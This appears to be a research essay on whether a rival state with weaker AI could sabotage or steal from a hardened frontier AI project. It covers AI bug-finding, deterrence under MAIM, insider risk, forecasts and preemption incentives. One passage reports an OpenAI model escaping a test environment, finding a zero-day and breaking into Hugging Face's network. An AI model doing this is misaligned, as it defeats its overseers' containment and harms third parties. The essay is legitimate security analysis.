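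Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, says that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted detection tasks.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because recognizing a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching a whole codebase for it. Suppose that 60 files out of 6,000 contain a flaw, and that a small model flags 90% of the flawed files but also 10% of the clean ones. If a tester shows it only the flawed files, it looks almost as good as a leading model. On the whole codebase, it flags 648 files, of which only 54 contain a flaw. A model that found the same 54 but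 wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean files would flag about 113 in total.

Epoch AI does credit Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms, among other advantages, partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a flaw is real. That helps a defender a lot if human review is its bottleneck. A trailing state may care less, since it could pay for the extra checking and would need only a few real flaws. A lag in finding flaws therefore seems to cost an attacker mostly money, unless its model can't find some flaws however much it spends.

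Trailing models apparently miss some flaws that the best models can find. In Booz Allen's tests, nine leading models failed to identify a real, previously unknown flaw that Anthropic's best models found. That result fits nested discovery, but it involves only one flaw.

The data transfer tool curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, offers evidence in the other direction. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview searched it in the spring. Only one of the model's five findings was a real flaw, and it was minor. Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find in curl.

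But Anthropic sent curl another 45 reports in the autumn. Of the 34 that curl has published, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and were still assessing nine, according to VulnCheck. Unless those six came from code written since the spring, the earlier tools and the first Mythos search had both missed them, which shows that one pass by a strong model can miss flaws even in code with few left.

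The rise in duplicates in the Glasswing ledger, from two in September to over 1,600 in November, is another possible clue. VulnCheck takes it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If all the duplicates were outside finds, such finds would make up 24% of the ledger's entries, excluding withdrawn ones, which is slightly above the highest rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found among human researchers. However, some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice, a problem that also inflated Herr and colleagues' first estimate. The figure also doesn't show whether the outside finds came from weaker models, equally strong models or people.

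A better test would run a weaker and a stronger model over the same code with the same budget, and count how many of the confirmed flaws found by the weaker model were also found by the stronger one. No such comparison seems to be public. Mozilla came close, but by the time Mythos Preview searched the code, Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found.

### How to read the autumn disclosures

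Disclosures continued in October, when Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*. Some led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, also reports 948 flaws in the core of Linux and a serious one in PHP, the language behind many websites.

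Optimists think that defenders are clearing a limited backlog of flaws, so each one that a leading model removes is one fewer for a trailing model to find. Two Mozilla engineers, Grinstead and Holler, compared Opus 4.6's results to the early days of fuzzing, when a new method exposed flaws that had built up for years. Holley said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

The pessimistic view is that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, so the backlog of known, unfixed flaws grows. Each published fix then shows attackers where to look, as it did with Firefox. A trailing state that stole the unpublished reports of these flaws would have thousands of leads, however weak its own models were.

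The autumn numbers fit both views. Anthropic's total of candidate flaws rose by 45% between early September and early November, which might mean that many more remain to be found. But Anthropic also launched a scanning service for open-source projects in October, so the rise may only reflect more searching. If the optimistic view is right, repeated searches of the same code will find fewer and fewer flaws. The thin results from curl fit that prediction, but curl is unusually well maintained.

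VulnCheck offers a third interpretation, that the flaws don't matter much. It has tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic found, and knows of only two that attackers have used. The rest may be hard to exploit, or users may have installed the fixes in time. The count is little evidence about states, because they try to hide their attacks.

The optimistic and pessimistic views may both be right, at different times. If the backlog is limited, the danger is greatest while fixes are public but many systems haven't installed them. After that, the trailing state's prospects get worse. A trailing state that expected this would have a reason to attack during the wave of disclosures instead of waiting for a better model.

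### Why a closed AI project is a harder target

All of these cases involve software that anyone can obtain. An attacker can download Firefox, practice on it indefinitely without being noticed, and read each fix as soon as Mozilla publishes it. The attacker can't do any of this with software that exists only inside an AI project. It would have to steal a copy or test its ideas on the live system, where each failure might raise an alarm.

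Windows is an intermediate case, because attackers can get the program but not the source code. Opus 4.8 triggered 71% of the Windows flaws, compared with 61% of the Firefox flaws, so it could locate flaws without the source code. But only Mythos Preview turned any of the Windows flaws into full exploits. Hiding the source code may hold back a trailing model more than a leading one. Ament and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as open-weight models get better at reconstructing source code from compiled programs.

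A project can also repair its internal software without telling anyone. The trailing state then has no published fix to study and has to find the flaw itself, with the full disadvantage of its lag in discovery.

But an AI project's staff and servers also use browsers, Linux, OpenSSH and much other public software, and an attacker can prepare against all of it in advance. For that software, the project has to win the race that Firefox's users lost. Unlike those users, it doesn't have to wait for an official release. When the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, the project can build and install the corrected version itself. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, this would have replaced a median wait of 19 days with the time it takes to test the change.

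## What strategists argue about sabotaging a hardened AI project

A state-backed AI project gets fixes sooner than ordinary users of the same software, and it also has plenty of money and a particular rival to worry about. Strategists disagree about whether a rival with weaker AI could sabotage such a project, and few say how far behind they assume the rival to be.

### One guarded target

A single project has far fewer systems to patch than the general public. It can adopt new defenses quickly, disconnect its most important machines from the internet and have AI models monitor the rest. But its attacker is a state that can keep trying for years, and the project depends on suppliers it doesn't control, employees a rival might recruit, and complex hardware that its own models may be unable to inspect fully.

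*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers, then considers how AI might change each one. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. The answer should be clearer for one project facing one rival, because some of the arguments then apply strongly and others only weakly. The last column of the table below shows how eight of the arguments apply to a hardened project.

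| Argument | Favors | In a hardened project |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design their own networks | Defender | Strong, since the project can isolate its training machines |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Defender | Strong, if the monitoring works |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Defender | Strong, since a lag hurts the attacker at each layer |
| Attacks take time | Defender | Strong, since the leader may get a better model midway |
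| Attackers need only one success | Attacker | True of theft, but not of a lasting delay |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attacker | Strong for a patient state |
| Defenders must keep systems reliable | Attacker | Strong, since downtime delays the project too |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attacker | Weak at first, perhaps stronger once a government joins |

Layers of defense multiply the effect of a lag. Suppose the attacker has to get through four layers and has a 50% chance at each. It gets through all four about 6% of the time, so it needs about 11 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If a lag lowers its chance at each layer to 30%, it gets through 0.8% of the time and needs about 86 attempts. On a closely monitored network, the defender would probably notice that many failures. But an attacker can use suppliers and insiders to get around the outer layers.

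*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls companies "trailing-edge organizations" if they rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes slowly. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many such companies have been reasonably safe because attackers had little to gain from them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to erode that protection by making attacks cheaper. A company that supplies a major AI project would lose the protection even if attacks got no cheaper, because a state would attack it for access to the project rather than for money.

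An AI project would presumably choose more careful suppliers than the average business, but one slow supplier might be enough to let an attacker in. If each of ten suppliers independently has a 90% chance of installing a fix in time, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. The leading project's advantage in AI does little to protect slow suppliers, because a trailing state can attack them through published flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its supply chains, especially to poorly secured operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Data centers depend on such computers for cooling and power.

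Insiders reduce the value of a lead even further. Lohn notes that they can do a lot of damage with little technical skill because they already have access. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China, reports a poll of about ten participants in a security workshop. They gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after screening.

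If every researcher is equally and independently likely to be compromised, cutting the group to 100 lowers that chance to 30%. AI can help shrink the group by doing work that would otherwise require people. In Dean's forecast, automation and stricter secrecy let the leading US company cut the number of employees with access to its most important secrets from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later.

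### Does a lead close the cyber route?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that automated bug fixing could help a project resist attack, and that better physical security and AI surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible too. A rival left with only missiles might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed that the most advanced AI was training there, perhaps after the project had started hiding its work.

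The paper gives no figure for the lag this would take, and acknowledges that the offense-defense balance is still unknown. If the leader's models find every flaw that the rival's can, and the project repairs flaws within a week, a one-month lead would be enough to stop attacks that depend on finding flaws, but even a lead of several years might not be enough if the rival's models can find flaws that the leader's miss.

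Wildeford, writing with Delaney, doubts that sabotage would stop a project even if the attackers got in. The developers could move training to another site or rebuild what they lost. They could also spread training across many sites, so that disabling one wouldn't stop it. This argument applies even if the attackers' AI is not behind, because it depends on the defender's ability to recover.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that in early 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States, which might never get far enough ahead to dominate it. This is a problem for MAIM because a rival has more reason to attack as it falls further behind, but less ability to break in. Cyber deterrence works only if there is some lag at which the rival is worried enough to attack and still able to do so.

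In a comment on Wildeford's article, a defender of MAIM replies that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if AI progress speeds up. At METR's doubling time, a leader six months ahead has AI that can do tasks 3.2 times as long as its rival's AI can. If the doubling took one month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. The commenter sees this as a reason for the rival to act, but it is also a reason to expect the rival to fail, because the attacking model would be further behind the defending one.

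Hendrycks and Khoja base their argument mainly on how vulnerable projects are now. They expect the dangerous period to begin when AIs take over AI research entirely, and they note that most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point. They think this gives rivals plenty of time to escalate sabotage step by step. If a project hardened itself and ignored these warnings, they argue, rivals would have clear evidence of hostile intent and could justify stronger measures.

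Human hackers and spies may be enough to sabotage a lightly defended project, so a rival's lag in AI may hardly matter. The rival would have months to act, but the leader's models would be improving faster than ever during that time, and the leader could use them for defense. The rival might therefore lose the ability to sabotage the project, so its best chance would come early.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how long hardening takes. In November 2024, 27 participants at another workshop considered a government that made AI security its top defense priority, with a budget of over $100 billion. 22% agreed that it could protect an entire frontier project against the most capable states within six months, and 56% disagreed. Dean estimates that hardening would take about 12 months for a project that can already withstand criminal gangs. These estimates support Hendrycks and Khoja, but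 they predate models that can find hundreds of flaws in a browser. AI has probably sped up the software work more than vetting employees or rebuilding sites.

Even the top security level in the forecast means only a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority state attempt to steal the model within two months. If a rival made six independent attempts of this kind in a year, it would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

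Estimates of the lag between states also vary. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China either already matches the new frontier models' cyber capabilities or will in slightly less than a year. The conclusions of some of the arguments above depend on where in that range the lag falls.

### Detection and deception

Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that AI helps defenders more than attackers even when both have equally good models. Current models are much better at detection, which defenders need, than at deception, which attackers need. Maschmeyer expects the defenders' advantage to grow as the stakes rise, because large organizations have more data for their defensive models to learn from and take more creativity to break into. Automation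 makes attackers faster but doesn't necessarily make them more likely to reach a particular target.

One of Maschmeyer's examples is the Chinese group that used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations. The agent relied almost entirely on known tools and succeeded against only a few targets. That success rate may be enough for a spy who would accept any of the 30 as a victim, but probably not for a state that has to reach one particular project.

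Maschmeyer develops the argument with another case in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026). An OpenAI model escaped from a supposedly secure test environment, found a zero-day by itself and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took 17,600 actions in four days, or about three a minute. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly with the help of AI agents.

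This case and the exploits that Mythos Preview built weaken Maschmeyer's claim that models struggle to produce anything original. The claim about stealth holds up better, since Opus 4.6 set off many alerts in the network contests. But those contests also suggest that Maschmeyer is too optimistic about defense, because the defending models often detected an intruder and still failed to stop it.

If Maschmeyer is right, a hardened project could resist an attacker whose AI is as good as its own, so it would not need a lead. But a lead would also be less useful. If elite state hackers gain little from AI, they lose little by having a worse model, so the lead's benefit would have to come mainly from using AI to catch human intruders.

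The theory holds only if both sides adopt AI, defenders install patches promptly, and nobody develops a new type of model that is much better at deception. Maschmeyer expects attackers to do well for a while against organizations that adopt AI slowly, before defenders gain a long-term advantage. A well-funded AI project should gain that advantage sooner than many of its suppliers.

### How much sabotage the AI 2027 forecast allows

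Dean's forecast gives numbers for both the gap in hacking ability and the damage from sabotage. It measures ability by the hacking horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete 50% of the time, based on how long the task would take a top five-person team. It measures damage by the slowdown, the percentage by which sabotage reduces the other side's pace of AI research. The table's horizons and slowdowns are Dean's, and the lag comes from interpolating between the dates for the leader.

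| Date | Leader's horizon | Trailing state's horizon | Ratio | Lag in months | Leader slows rival by | Rival slows leader by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4 | 11 | under 1% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 | 6 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 | 2 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 | 2 | 10% | 3% |
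| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 | 2.5 | 40% | 5% |

In the scenario, the lag shrinks from six months to two and a half over 2027, partly because China steals the leader's best model early that year. Yet the ratio between the horizons grows from 2.5 to 50 because the leader's AI is improving so fast. During an acceleration like that, a lag of two and a half months could be a bigger handicap than a lag of six months is now.

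The trailing state never slows the leader much. If a 5% slowdown means losing 5% of each month's progress, the trailing state would need ten years to delay the leader by six months, Delaney's minimum for an effective campaign. A 40% slowdown would cause the same delay in 15 months. The leader slows a Chinese project by 40% even after the project has moved its staff to a guarded zone and cut the zone off from outside networks, so Dean doesn't expect isolation alone to stop a much stronger attacker.

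These figures are mostly Dean's judgment. The main outside evidence comes from the poll of about ten people, which also asked how large an advantage in hacking horizon the United States would need to gain an extra month's lead within three months through sabotage. The combined answer was about 23 times, which Dean treats as a range of 10 to 50. This question is about an attacker stronger than the defender, the reverse of the case that matters for MAIM. The poll data include no matching question about a weaker attacker, so the 5% has less support than the 40%.

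The forecast of hacking ability looks fairly good so far, though the largest jump it predicts is still to come. Five hours of work for a five-person team is 25 person-hours, not far above the 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones. Mythos Preview has completed The Last Ones, but without active defenders.

### A benchmark from physical strikes

One simulation estimates how long a country would take to reach superintelligence after strikes destroyed various amounts of its AI computing capacity, which gives an idea of what a cyberattack would have to achieve. In the simulation, destroying 50% to 90% of existing capacity in a single round of strikes causes surprisingly little delay, because so much new capacity is already on the way.

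Suppose capacity doubles every year. A country that loses 90% of its machines but keeps adding new ones at the planned rate has 55% of its planned capacity after one year, 78% after two, and 89% after three. By then, it is only about two months behind its original schedule.

Attacks on chip factories cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long if they come early enough. Destroying new capacity month after month as it appears causes the longest delays. Even then, no strike in the final year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The defending government can also give 90% of the surviving capacity to its leading AI company, which almost cancels out the effect of some strikes.

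A cyberattack that shuts machines down without destroying them would usually delay a project less. If it disabled 90% of the project's capacity for a month, the project would lose about 0.9 months of work. To cause a six-month delay, the attacker would have to keep those machines out of action for nearly seven months.

But missiles can't undo research already done, whereas an intruder might quietly corrupt data or experiments. Dean suggests a lasting hidden bug could delay a project for weeks or months. That would require stealth, which Maschmeyer considers AI's main weakness as an attacker. The simulation covers only computing capacity and assumes the defender keeps paying for new data centers, so it can't show how well a hidden bug would work.

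### Why theft can succeed at a larger lag

A thief needs only one successful operation, while the saboteur in the earlier example needed nine to cause a six-month delay. The table applies this difference to a state that can make 20 independent attempts.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | At least one success | At least nine successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 88% | under 0.1% |
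| 20% | 99% | 1% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 75% |

To have a 50% chance of succeeding overall, the thief needs a 3.4% chance of success on each attempt, while the saboteur needs about 43%. If every three months of lag halved the chance that an attempt succeeds, the thief could be about 11 months further behind than the saboteur and have the same overall chance of success.

The real difference is probably smaller, because each theft is harder than each disruption. If a theft attempt were only a tenth as likely to succeed as an act of sabotage at the same lag, the thief could be only about one month further behind. The thief also has to copy out a very large file. Dean forecasts that the leading model will take up 10 terabytes in April 2027, so copying it in two months would require a continuous transfer of about 15 megabits a second. A project can limit its outgoing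 traffic to less than that, which should help against any attacker, however good its AI is.

But an attacker that steals the leader's model no longer lags behind when it attempts sabotage later, at least until the leader builds something better. So a lead that prevents sabotage but not theft may not last. In the workshop poll of 27 people, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from a US company before 2030.

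### Pressure to act early

A rival that expects to fall further behind has a reason to attack while it still can. But waiting has a benefit too, because the threat may turn out not to be real. Let r be the chance that the leader is really about to gain dominance, B the rival's loss if it does, and C the cost of an attack, including retaliation. If an attack is worthwhile at all, attacking now is better than waiting to find out when

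chance of success now − chance of success later > C × (1 − r) / (r × B)

If B is 100, C is 10 and r is 50%, the right-hand side is 10 percentage points. The rival should then attack now if the leader's growing lead would cut its chance of success from 40% to 20%, but wait if that chance would fall only to 35%. A rival whose chance has already fallen to 5% has little left to lose by waiting. The pressure to attack is therefore greatest when the lead is growing quickly but is still small enough for attacks to work.

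Retaliation raises C, which makes waiting more attractive. Wildeford notes that in 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that attacked anyway might try to do as much as possible at once. Maschmeyer warns that better defenses could also lead attackers to put everything into one massive operation before defensive AI learns their methods, and that they would be more likely to lose control of such an operation.

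Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. For this reason, MAIM advises states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Instead of MAIM, RAND researcher Mazarr recommends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, conceal and harden its own in case the promise fails. Mazarr thinks MAIM would leave both sides ready to start a war over ambiguous intelligence, and expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces a single moment of defeat.

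If progress is gradual, a rival loses little by waiting, and hardening is less likely to provoke an attack. But Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and a state that sees AI's abilities doubling every few months may not consider that gradual. Hardening could also make attacking now look better by lowering the chance of success later, especially if the rival can watch it happening.

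RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses a series of game-theory models and also finds that the option of a preemptive strike strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

Wargames suggest that some players would act on such incentives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which describes six runs of another exercise, players advising the US president learn that China has decided on a $200 billion program to build human-level AI within 12 months. Dean estimates that hardening a project against the most capable states also takes 12 months. A project that began hardening on the day of such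 a decision would be vulnerable for most of the year, and its rival would know roughly when the opportunity for sabotage would end.

These games are better evidence of what people would attempt than of whether it would work, because organizers usually decide how well an attack goes. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) had members of Congress play against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, but the scenario was a crisis over Taiwan. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from another Washington think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. Repeating such an exercise with different capability lags could show when players give up on cyberattacks and turn to missiles or negotiation.
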